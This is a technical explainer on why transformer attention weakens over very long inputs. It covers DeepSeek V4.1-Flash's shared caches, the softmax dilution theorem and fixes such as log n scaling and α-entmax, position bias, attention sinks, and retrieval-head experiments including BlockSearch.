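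In V4, each layer makes its own cache. In V4.1-Flash, the first two of the 40 layers use only a window, and the other 38 draw on distant text through caches that several layers share. Only four of those 38 layers write to a shared cache. Of the remaining 34, four make a fresh selection from an existing cache, and 30 reuse both an existing cache and an earlier layer's selection. The model also stores each number in the shared caches in about 4 bits.

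The result is 890 bytes per token, which we can again reconstruct. Each entry takes 356 bytes, of which 288 are for the combined key and value and 68 are for the indexer. Three of the four caches merge pairs of tokens, so they need 178 bytes per token each, while the fourth keeps every token separate and needs 356, for a total of 890. At a million tokens, this comes to 0.89 gigabytes, plus a small amount for the recent tokens in each layer's window. The total is less than a 270th of the cache in the worked example.

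Two further changes reduce computation. The upper 20 layers take their cache from the output of the lower 20, so nearly all of the prompt needs to pass through only the lower half of the network. In the upper half, one layer searches the full text and picks at most 2,048 blocks of eight tokens, and all later layers search only within those blocks. According to DeepSeek, the computation per new token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The same growth in context would increase it about 35-fold for the dense model with 7 billion parameters.

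Sharing also means that one mistake can affect many layers. The selected blocks contain at most 16,384 tokens, about 1.6% of a million-token text. If the searching layer leaves out a relevant passage, no layer in the upper half can read it directly for that token unless the passage is within the most recent 128 tokens. Otherwise, the passage can influence the token only through what the lower half has already passed along. In the lower half, a poor selection also affects the next five layers.

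V4.1-Flash takes another shortcut when it resumes from a saved cache, which leaves out the window layers' recent keys and values. Rebuilding them exactly would require processing the last 128 × L tokens, where L is the number of layers, because each layer depends on the window of the layer below. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 tokens and reports that this barely affects the quality of the replies. If so, little important information reaches a token through a long chain of windows, at least in a model that has other routes to distant text. But the rebuilt values depend on where the saved text ended, so the model can perform slightly different calculations on two identical prompts if different amounts of each were cached.

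DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability in its own tests, but acknowledges that errors in selection and reconstruction could cause failures in cases it has not tried. It writes that "no finite test suite can cover every extreme input and deployment condition". In a published comparison of the models before their final training for use as assistants, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, and the earlier V4-Flash scored 44.7. The scores are close even though the newer model has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

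On a test of factual knowledge, by contrast, the score rose from 30.1 to 42.3. This would fit a small loss on long inputs that other improvements offset. However, some tests with short inputs also showed no gain, so the comparison can't settle the question. An ablation with full attention at the same size would settle it, but would require training a large model on million-token texts with the heavy computation that these designs are meant to avoid.

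### The context windows on offer

Context windows of about a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, are now common at the upper end of the market. DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1-Flash both have one, and DeepSeek was also able to run its million-token tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2025, Meta announced a 10-million-token window for its open model Llama 4 Scout.

Models usually reach these lengths late in their training. DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and extended them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4.1-Flash trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first three quarters of its data, then on sequences of up to a million. Developers don't always use the full window in their own evaluations. DeepSeek limited V4 to 512,000 tokens in its coding and web-search evaluations.

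The size of the context window is often the only relevant figure that outsiders have for a closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose what share of layers in their leading models uses full attention, whether the models merge or select tokens, or how they rebuild a saved cache. OpenAI and Google have published the designs of their open models gpt-oss and Gemma 3, but their closed models may be designed differently. An outside evaluator therefore can't work out from the specifications which parts of a long text a closed model might miss, and a provider could change the design between versions without changing the advertised window.

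## What mathematics predicts as inputs grow

Researchers have worked out how fast attention dilution must reduce a token's weight as a text grows, and which changes to the attention formula would prevent this. They have also studied positions that did not occur in training, and the tendency of a text's start and end to influence the output more than its middle. Their proofs apply to models of any size that meet the assumptions, but they don't show at what length a particular model begins to fail.

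### The dilution theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that with ordinary attention the weight on every single token tends to zero as the text grows. Suppose that one query gives scores to $n$ tokens, that the lowest score is $m$ and that the highest is $M$. The difference $\delta = M - m$ is the spread. In the softmax formula, the top of the fraction for any token is at most $e^M$, while the total underneath is at least $n$ times $e^m$. It follows that

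$$\text{weight} \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

The same reasoning gives a lower bound of $e^{-\delta}/n$. For a fixed spread, all weights therefore shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Some models divide the scores by a temperature before applying the softmax. The formula above is for a temperature of 1, and at temperature $\theta$, $\delta/\theta$ replaces $\delta$.

The proof also has to show that the spread can't keep growing with the text, because otherwise the bound would be worthless. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its first layer only receives vectors from a finite list. Feed-forward networks are continuous functions, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded set of vectors to another such set. Attention outputs weighted averages of values, which can't lie outside the range of those values. In every layer, queries and keys therefore stay within limits that don't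 depend on the length of the text, and so do their dot products. Rotary encoding doesn't change this, because rotating a vector leaves its length the same.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous components, a temperature above zero and a softmax over all tokens. Many current models break the last assumption in some layers. In the sparse layers of DeepSeek-V4, for example, the number of tokens in the softmax stops growing, and the difficulty moves to the step that selects those tokens.

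Veličković and colleagues also show how dilution leads to wrong answers. Suppose a model with a single attention head must name the largest item in a list where all the other items are equal. Once the weight on the largest item falls below the precision of the computer's numbers, the head's output is the same as for a list without that item. The model then gives the same answer for both lists, and that answer is wrong for one of them. They also trained a one-head network to find the largest of up to 16 items and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The network was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, compared with 10% for guessing. A large language model has thousands of heads and trains on much longer inputs, so these percentages don't apply to it.

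### The score gap that a long text requires

A single relevant token keeps most of the weight only if it scores well above the rest. If it leads all other tokens by a gap $g$ and the others tie, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

With a gap of 10, $e^g$ is about 22,000. Among 1,000 tokens, the relevant one gets 96% of the weight, but among a million it gets only 2%. Solving the formula for $g$ gives the gap that a model needs to hold a weight $w$:

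$$g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The second term doesn't depend on length, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the gap.

| Tokens | Weight with a gap of 10 | Gap needed for 50% | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

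A relevant passage usually has more than one token, and the attention weights of its tokens add up. If 100 tokens in a million each have a pre-softmax score 10 higher than the rest, together they receive 69% of the weight.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in practice by running a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open models. In Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.69 across heads, and the maximum was 14.78. Gemma 7B had a similar average, 5.82, but a maximum of 32.74.

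With a spread of 5.69, a head can give a single token at most 7% of the weight among 4,000 tokens, and 0.03% among a million. So the average head can't look up one word in a long text, but it was already blending many tokens in the code file and probably wasn't looking up single words at 4,000 tokens either. A head with a spread of 14.78 could still give one token 72% of the weight among a million tokens and 21% among ten million. The widest spread in Gemma 7B would let a head single out one token in any text a person could assemble.

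These are upper limits because they are calculated with every competing token at the lowest score. If the competitors of Gemma 2B's sharpest head scored halfway between its lowest and highest values, the gap would be 7.4, and the top token would get 0.16% of the weight among a million tokens instead of 72%. The measured spreads also come from a single file, while the $\delta$ in the theorem has to cover every possible text. The theorem and these measurements therefore leave a very wide range of possible outcomes for the heads that matter most.

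### Adaptive temperature and log n scaling

A lower temperature widens all score gaps. At a temperature of zero, the highest-scoring token would take all the weight at any length, but large models are hard to train that way. If developers set the temperature to zero only after training, the model fails in cases it used to get right where the correct token's score was high but not the highest.

Veličković and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive temperature. The model measures how evenly a head has spread its weights and, when they are too even, lowers the temperature using a curve fitted in advance. In the experiment on finding the largest item, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with the new formula, also improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. But the method has no guarantee, and Veličković and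 colleagues write that it doesn't escape their theorem.

Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ avoids this limitation, because the scores then grow with the length of the text. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this and tested it on translation. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones.

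In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) arrived at the same formula by experiment. He gave a model of 162 million parameters a separate adjustable score multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, and the trained multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. His version multiplies scores by $s \log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. A token whose score is $g$ higher than another's then gets $n^{sg}$ times the other's weight, instead of $e^g$ times. As the text grows, the top token's weight approaches 1 if it leads every other token by more than $1/s$, but every weight still goes to zero if all scores lie within $1/s$ of one another.

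With $s = 0.43$, for example, the threshold is a gap of about 2.3. A token that leads by 5 gets over 99.9% of the weight at both a thousand and a million tokens. Under ordinary softmax, it gets 13% at a thousand tokens and 0.015% at a million. With the same $s$, a token that leads by only 2 falls from 28% to 13% as the input grows from a thousand to a million tokens. The guarantee therefore depends on the model having learned to score relevant tokens above irrelevant ones by more than the threshold.

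Nakanishi's model retrieved a seven-digit number from texts about ten times as long as those it had trained on, while the same model with ordinary softmax failed beyond short lengths. But he had also slowed the rotary encoding in both models without retraining them, and the ordinary model did worse after this change even on short texts. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much the new encoding impaired each model. Switching to the scaled formula only after training gave a smaller improvement.

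Too much scaling causes the opposite problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified layer in which every pair of tokens has cosine similarity $\rho$. If the multiplier is $\gamma \log n$, the behaviour changes abruptly at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below that value, each token attends almost evenly to the whole text, and without residual connections all the output vectors end up pointing the same way. Above it, each token attends only to itself and receives no information from the others. With $\rho = 0.5$, the boundary is at $2 \log n$.

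The choice of $\log n$ depends on assumptions about the scores. If they behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the critical multiplier grows only with $\sqrt{\log n}$, because the highest score already rises as the number of scores grows. Real scores are neither all alike nor random, and a multiplier that suits one head may be wrong for another.

### Attention with exact zeros

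Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a million irrelevant tokens can take most of the total even if each one gets very little. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with α-entmax, a function that cuts off all tokens below a threshold:

$$w_i = \left[(\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the plus sign means that negative results become zero. The threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes ordinary softmax, and higher values of $\alpha$ produce more zeros.

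In the first section's worked example, the scores were 4 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" and 0 for the other two words. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the formula halves the scores to 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a threshold of 1 gives "keys" a weight of $(2-1)^2 = 1$. The other words get a weight of 0, and adding a million more words with a score of 0 would not change any of these weights. With this $\alpha$, a token whose original score is at least 2 higher than every other token's gets all the weight, however long the input is.

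The general guarantee is weaker than this example may suggest. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that attention stays concentrated if the number of tokens above the threshold grows more slowly than the text length $n$, for example as $\sqrt{n}$. Nothing in the formula ensures this slower growth, and nothing ensures that the relevant token is above the threshold. If its score is too low, α-entmax drops the token completely, whereas softmax would still pass on a trace of it.

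The threshold can also interact badly with position encoding. ALiBi subtracts a penalty in proportion to distance, so with the threshold, a head can't attend to anything beyond a certain distance. With rotary encoding, a head may be unable to attend to tokens at some distances.

Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens to recall values paired with keys. At 16,384 tokens, plain α-entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ scored 66.8%, while softmax scored 80.2%. They attribute such failures to attention scores spreading out as the text grows, so that a fixed threshold excludes too much. Their adaptive version, ASEntmax, lets each head learn how to rescale its attention scores with length. At 65,536 tokens, it scored 95.3%, compared with 26.7% for Nakanishi's method, 9.3% for plain α-entmax and 3.0% for softmax. On a sorting task, however, every method failed at eight times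 the training length.

They also trained language models of 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. When the models had to find a short passage in 16,000 tokens of simple filler, ASEntmax succeeded in 97.4% of cases and softmax in 0.8%. In a harder version with 8,000 tokens, ASEntmax succeeded in only 25.4%, so attention weights of exactly zero didn't solve retrieval in general.

In practice, replacements for softmax also need specialised software and don't work with FlashAttention, as *TabICLv2* (2026) points out. Vasylenko and colleagues, for example, use a fast program written for α-entmax. Log n scaling avoids this problem because the model only multiplies the query by a number before computing attention as usual.

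### Sharp attention on the wrong token

Concentrated attention is useful only if it falls on the right token. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested whether it does with a very simple memory task. The model sees a string of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the model must give the most recently stored digit. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1. A single attention head with suitable weights can do this by attending to the last "write".

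Transformers trained on strings of 512 symbols, in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", were tested on rarer kinds of strings, some with 98% "ignore" instructions and some with 10%. They made occasional, irregular errors on both kinds, called attention glitches. The number of errors varied widely even between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A small LSTM, whose fixed-size state only had to hold one digit, made no errors in any of 100 runs after seeing a twentieth as much training data.

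Dilution can explain errors on the strings full of "ignore" instructions, where the last "write" may be far back. It explains the other errors less well, because in those strings the correct "write" is usually only a few symbols away, with many similar ones before it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded concentrated attention during training, errors fell by a factor of about ten but did not disappear. After this training, some heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong "write", such as one near the start of the string.

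Training on the rare kinds of strings worked far better than anything else the researchers tried, and 6 of the 25 models trained this way made no errors in the tests. The researchers suggest that glitches may also cause some of the factual errors of real language models, but they didn't test this. Their main experiments used models with around 19 million parameters, and a current model can often avoid the problem by writing out intermediate steps. Even so, the experiment is relevant to the cures for dilution, because they can sharpen a head's attention without making it more accurate.

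### Positions beyond the training length

Dilution would occur even if a model handled every position perfectly. Texts longer than any in training cause a separate problem, because rotary encoding produces angles for them that did not occur in training.

A head with 128 numbers per query has 64 rotating pairs. If it is trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens with the usual settings, 46 of those pairs complete at least one full turn over that distance, so training covers all their angles. The other 18 turn too slowly. The slowest reaches only 27 degrees after 4,096 tokens, but 217 degrees after 32,768. No theorem determines what the learned queries and keys will do at an angle they were never trained for.

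Methods for extending the context window bring these angles back into the range covered in training. Position interpolation divides every position by a constant. With a factor of 8, token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 had before. This also slows the fast pairs. In the fastest pair, the angle between neighbouring tokens falls from 57 degrees to 7, which makes word order harder to detect.

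Changing the base of the encoding avoids much of that loss. Pair $i$ turns by $b^{-2i/d}$ radians per token, where $i$ starts at 0, $d$ is the dimension of the query vector and the base $b$ is normally 10,000. Increasing $b$ to 500,000 leaves the fastest pair unchanged and makes the slowest turn 47 times more slowly. YaRN, another widely used method, slows the slow pairs further, leaves the fast ones nearly unchanged and scales up the attention scores to counter dilution.

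All these methods keep the angles within bounds, but none guarantees that the model will use them correctly. The combinations of fast and slow angles are still new to the model, and two distant tokens differ less in the slow pairs than they did before. Nakanishi's ordinary model got worse even on short texts after its base went up 50-fold, so changing the encoding without further training can make a model worse. Developers therefore usually continue training on longer texts after stretching the encoding.

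A positional encoding that lets a model attend over longer contexts can also make dilution worse. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) presents such an encoding and reports that the attention weights flatten more as the context grows. It adds log n scaling to compensate.

### Why the start and end of a text have more influence

In a model with several layers, a token can influence the output both directly and through other tokens. The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), reviewing earlier work, states that early tokens lie on exponentially more computational paths than late ones. In a two-layer model with a three-token text, there are three paths from the first token to the last position, two from the second and one from the third. With ten layers, there are 55, 10 and 1.

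*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, in a model made only of attention layers, the share of influence that comes from the first token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. The theorem assumes that the learned matrices stay within fixed bounds. It relies on softmax never giving a permitted token zero weight, so the influence along any path never falls to zero. A sliding window slows this convergence but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can attend to a fixed block at the start, the influence collects in that block instead of in the first token alone.

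In the three-token example, suppose every token attends evenly to itself and its predecessors. After one layer, each token supplies a third of the last position's vector. After two layers, the first, second and third tokens supply 61%, 28% and 11%, and after three layers they supply 79%, 18% and 4%.

Trained models don't collapse onto their first token in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by including residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. If $\lambda$ is the share that comes from attention, a layer with attention weights $A$ passes on

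$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$$

where $I$ stands for leaving every token as it is. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two-layer shares in the example become 32%, 24% and 44%. The first and last tokens now both count for more than the one in the middle. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift further influence towards the end.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, as layers are added without limit, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the values of $\lambda$ add up to infinity. Real models have a finite number of layers, so how influence is distributed across positions at a given depth matters more in practice. The researchers estimated $\lambda$ for each layer of several trained models and compared the predicted influence of each position with the measured one. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the two curves was 0.09, compared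 with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

This is strong evidence that the architecture itself contributes to a pattern often found in tests, in which language models make less use of the middle of a text. But the theory leaves out the feed-forward networks and averages over many texts. It describes a general tendency, and a relevant passage in the middle can overcome it if its content attracts enough attention. In many applications, the developer's standing instructions come first and the user's latest message comes last, so the tendency would mainly affect documents and earlier conversation in between.

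### Why the theorems don't settle what a model will do

The dilution theorem describes what eventually happens as inputs grow, but it may not constrain attention until they are very long. For a head with a spread of 14.78, the upper limit $e^\delta/n$ stays above 100% until the text reaches 2.6 million tokens, so it rules out nothing for shorter texts. In Vasylenko and colleagues' recall task, softmax still scored 97.8% at 64 times the length of its training sequences.

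A small weight also doesn't mean the information is lost. Suppose a relevant token with a value of +1 gets 2% of the weight, and the other 98% is spread over a million tokens whose values are +1 or −1 at random. The irrelevant values nearly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.001. The signal of 0.02 is about twenty times larger, and a later layer could amplify it. Veličković and colleagues accept that, in models with a causal mask and residual connections, later layers can widen the spread again after an earlier one has diluted it. Their theorem still applies to those later layers, but the length at which it takes effect there can't be inferred from the earlier layer. Recovering the signal is less certain if the other values don't cancel, for instance because the text contains many passages that resemble the relevant one.

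Training on long texts can widen the gaps directly. Keeping half the attention weight on one token requires a gap of 8.3 among 4,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. Making every entry in the query and key matrices about 29% larger would be enough. That seems easily achievable, although the same matrices also have to work for short texts. Veličković and colleagues warn that large model weights encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the top score.

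To predict a failure at, say, 500,000 tokens, an evaluator would need to know the model's score gaps on that text, which heads the task depends on, and how small a signal the later layers can still use. Outsiders cannot measure any of these for a closed model. The theorems also apply to a safety instruction in the same way as to any other sentence. A model might retrieve a phone number from the middle of a long text but fail to apply a rule from the same page, or the reverse, and either outcome would be consistent with every theorem in this section.

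## What measurements inside models show

Developers of open models publish the learned parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these models and record their queries, keys and attention weights. Researchers use these records to check whether dilution happens in practice and whether it accounts for wrong answers on long inputs.

### Attention weight and contribution

The simplest measurement is the total attention weight that one head gives to a passage's tokens. A high total doesn't prove that the passage matters, because the head multiplies each token's weight by that token's value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 5% to a token whose value vector has length 10. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, while the second adds one of length 0.5.

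*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) used this argument to explain a puzzle about BERT, an early Transformer from Google. BERT gives very large weights to the tokens that separate two pieces of text, but changing those weights didn't affect its predictions. Direction also matters, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. In Meta's Llama-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that a token with a high weight doesn't necessarily have a large value vector, or one that points the same way as the layer's output.

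A more informative measurement is a passage's share of that output. The output of an attention layer is a sum over tokens, so it splits exactly into a part from passage $P$ and a part from everything else:

$$a = a_P + a_{\text{rest}}, \qquad \text{share of } P = \frac{\lVert a_P\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The shares of different passages don't have to add up to 100%, because their vectors can point in different directions. A large share also describes only one layer, and later layers may not use what the passage contributed there. To show that an answer depends on a particular head or passage, researchers have to change something inside the model, for example by switching the head off, and see whether the answer changes.

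### Attention sinks

In many models, much of the attention weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A head has to distribute its weight among the tokens even when none of them is relevant to the current query.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes the first token a convenient attention sink. Every later token can attend to it, and its own vector doesn't depend on the text that follows. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token has unusually short key and value vectors. It still gets a high attention score because its key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Since its value vector is short, a head that gives it most of the attention weight adds very little to the layer's output.

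Attention sinks may keep tokens from blending together too much as they pass through many layers, as *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues. If a model always had a special start token in training, removing that token also removed the sink. Models trained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink at the first token.

Because of sinks, a low total weight on the text isn't necessarily a malfunction. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its context, compared with 41.4% after a training method designed to counter dilution. But these figures are shares of attention weight, and the content can still supply most of the output if the sink's value vector is short enough. Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and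 text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input and influences the model's output.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads, the small group of heads that fetch distant text, are easier to link to a model's answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for them with a needle test, which hides a short relevant passage in long filler text and asks a question about it. For each token of the answer, they checked which input token had the highest weight in each head. If that token was in the hidden passage and matched the token the model wrote, they counted it as copied by that head. A head's score is the fraction of the passage's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token passage scores 0.9.

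The researchers ran about 600 of these tests on each model. Only 3% to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. Fine-tuning a model for chat or for longer inputs hardly changed which heads did the copying.

Researchers can disable a head by zeroing the part of the layer's output matrix that passes on the head's result. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In one example, the hidden passage recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, the answer was fluent but wrong, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

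Disabling the same heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. It lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23% and impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question. It hardly affected answers that came directly from the model's stored knowledge.

Wu and colleagues also examined wrong answers from models with no heads disabled. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the attention sink. In other cases the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

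The score only detects word-for-word copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may therefore miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, and that heads selected using it may matter less in other subject areas.

Models also differ in how much they rely on a few heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal answers over answers they gave with retrieval heads disabled. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of long-context tasks from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.2 when random other heads were disabled instead. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved from 44.7 to 45.6, and disabling random heads worked slightly better. They attribute Qwen's result to its retrieval ability being spread over more heads.

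### Finding a passage and using it

A model can contain the information it needs and still give a wrong answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) showed this with probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. The probes could often locate the relevant information in the text even when the model didn't use it in its answer. However, a probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, and the rest of the model may have no way of extracting it.

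*DySCO* offers stronger evidence, because its researchers also intervened. They gave Qwen3-8B a long list of links between points and asked it to follow a path from one point to another. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the total attention weight on it fell sharply. The top 5% is a loose standard, since it includes 50 links out of a thousand.

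The researchers then used the retrieval heads to select important tokens and raised the scores of those tokens in every head. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy on the whole path rose from 19% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 32% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. When they selected tokens with random heads instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 20%, so the retrieval heads contained useful information that the rest of the model had underused. At 32,000 tokens, the intervention raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 21% to 33%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 1% to 2%.

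### Retrieval at a million tokens

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) measured this difference between finding and using information in much longer contexts. The paper presented BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that does the work of a search engine. The model processes a collection of documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a search query, and then has to write the code of the document that answers the query.

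The researchers trained BlockSearch on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens. Tokens in a document attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, and position numbers restart with each document. The query always starts at position 300. Even the largest collection therefore uses only positions seen in training, so unfamiliar positions, a common explanation for failure on long inputs, can't explain any failure here.

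The table shows results for 400 web search queries. The standard retriever is built from the same base model and trained on the same data, but it turns each document into a single vector and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's. The last two columns refer to layer 19 of 28, where the first digit of the answer becomes predictable.

| Documents | BlockSearch correct | Standard retriever correct | Queries where at least one head ranks the right document first | Right document's share of the layer's output |
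|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 8% | 0.01 |

While the right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, the total strength of the layer's output fell by only 36%. Text from other documents took the right document's place, so later layers received a signal of similar strength about the wrong documents. With 10,000 documents, BlockSearch gave 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it wasn't falling back on a fixed answer.

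Single heads found the right document more often than the model named it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked it first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 18.8%. This comparison flatters the heads, since one success among 16 is enough and the model can't know which head is right. When the researchers added up the scores from all heads, the right document came first for 6% of queries at 5,000 documents and for none at 10,000. (One row in the paper's results lists nearly 100% for the single-head measure at every size, which contradicts this detailed analysis.)

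The researchers also found that, in the six heads in this layer that do most of the retrieval, the right document's weight fell from 82% to 0.2% as the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000. The ratio of its weight to the combined weight of all other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, as in the dilution theorem. The remaining factor of 140 comes from the right document's scores falling relative to those of the other documents.

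Those scores probably fell because the query vector changed. BlockSearch processes each document separately, so a document's keys are almost the same whether the collection is small or large. But the query vector in layer 19 depends on what earlier layers have retrieved. If those layers retrieve less of the right document, the query becomes less specific, and the document becomes harder for the next layer to find.

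The larger collections were also harder for a reason unrelated to attention. For each query, the largest collection, with 10,000 documents, contained the right document and 24 similar but wrong ones. The smaller collections kept all 400 right documents but only a random selection of the wrong ones. Each query therefore had 24 near misses in the largest collection, but an average of only 0.25 in the collection of 500. This would explain why the standard retriever also did much worse on the larger collections, although it has no softmax over documents that could cause dilution.

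### Two repairs and their limits

Gollapudi and colleagues tried two remedies for dilution. They trained a version of BlockSearch with log n scaling, which widens the score gaps as the collection grows. They also had the original model make a shortlist partway through, so that its later layers attended only to the 256 documents with the highest scores. With 10,000 documents, log n scaling raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%, and the shortlist raised it to 18.8%. The two together reached 20.0%, almost the same as the standard retriever's 20.2%. This recovery is good evidence that dilution caused most of BlockSearch's disadvantage.

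An artificial sink helped much less. It adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so a head can leave some of its weight unused. The model trained with it reached only 2.5%, since the sink doesn't increase the right document's weight relative to the others.

The repaired model still named the right document for only 18.8% of queries, although the shortlist included it for 96%. With log n scaling alone, the right document's weight in the retrieval heads was still only 2%. A shortlist of 256 documents is no longer than the collections BlockSearch trained on, and BlockSearch had been right 95.8% of the time with 500 mostly unrelated documents. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from choosing between similar documents.

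On another benchmark, which asks who likes a particular thing and depends on exact words, the repaired model got 13.5% right with 10,000 documents, while the standard retriever got 2.9%. But keeping the web-search collection in memory took about 100 gigabytes, compared with 20 megabytes for the standard retriever's index. Retrieval training also lowered the original BlockSearch model's score on a general knowledge test from 40.2% to 33.6%.

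### Length and competition

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of similar text. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. The rest of the input was either neutral filler or more sentences of the same form, with nouns drawn from a list of 51. Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

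Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right at least 96% of the time at 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but with competing sentences its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the shorter tests on all five models, the attention weight on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss of performance, while the logarithm of the length explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly changed until the attention weight on the correct sentence fell to about 35%, and then it dropped steeply. A model's attention to a passage can therefore fall considerably before any error appears.

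However, some competing sentences gave a different code for the same noun, and the prompt didn't indicate which was correct. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 such contradictions on average, so a model choosing among the codes at random would be right about 2% of the time. Dividing attention among them is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, and the attention weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu's results are therefore better evidence about contradictory text than about similar text in general. Liu also didn't change the attention weights, so the results can't establish that low weight caused the errors.

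Another of Liu's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Blocking attention to the neutral filler while keeping every position number the same reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens to about 50%, although it should have made the task easier. The model had probably never encountered such large gaps between positions in training.

### From small open models to large closed ones

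Retrieval heads are probably common in larger models too. Wu and colleagues found them in all four model families they examined, including a model with 34 billion parameters and one that combines eight expert networks. *DySCO* also succeeded with Qwen3-32B, which suggests that models of that size still give relevant text too little weight. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B.

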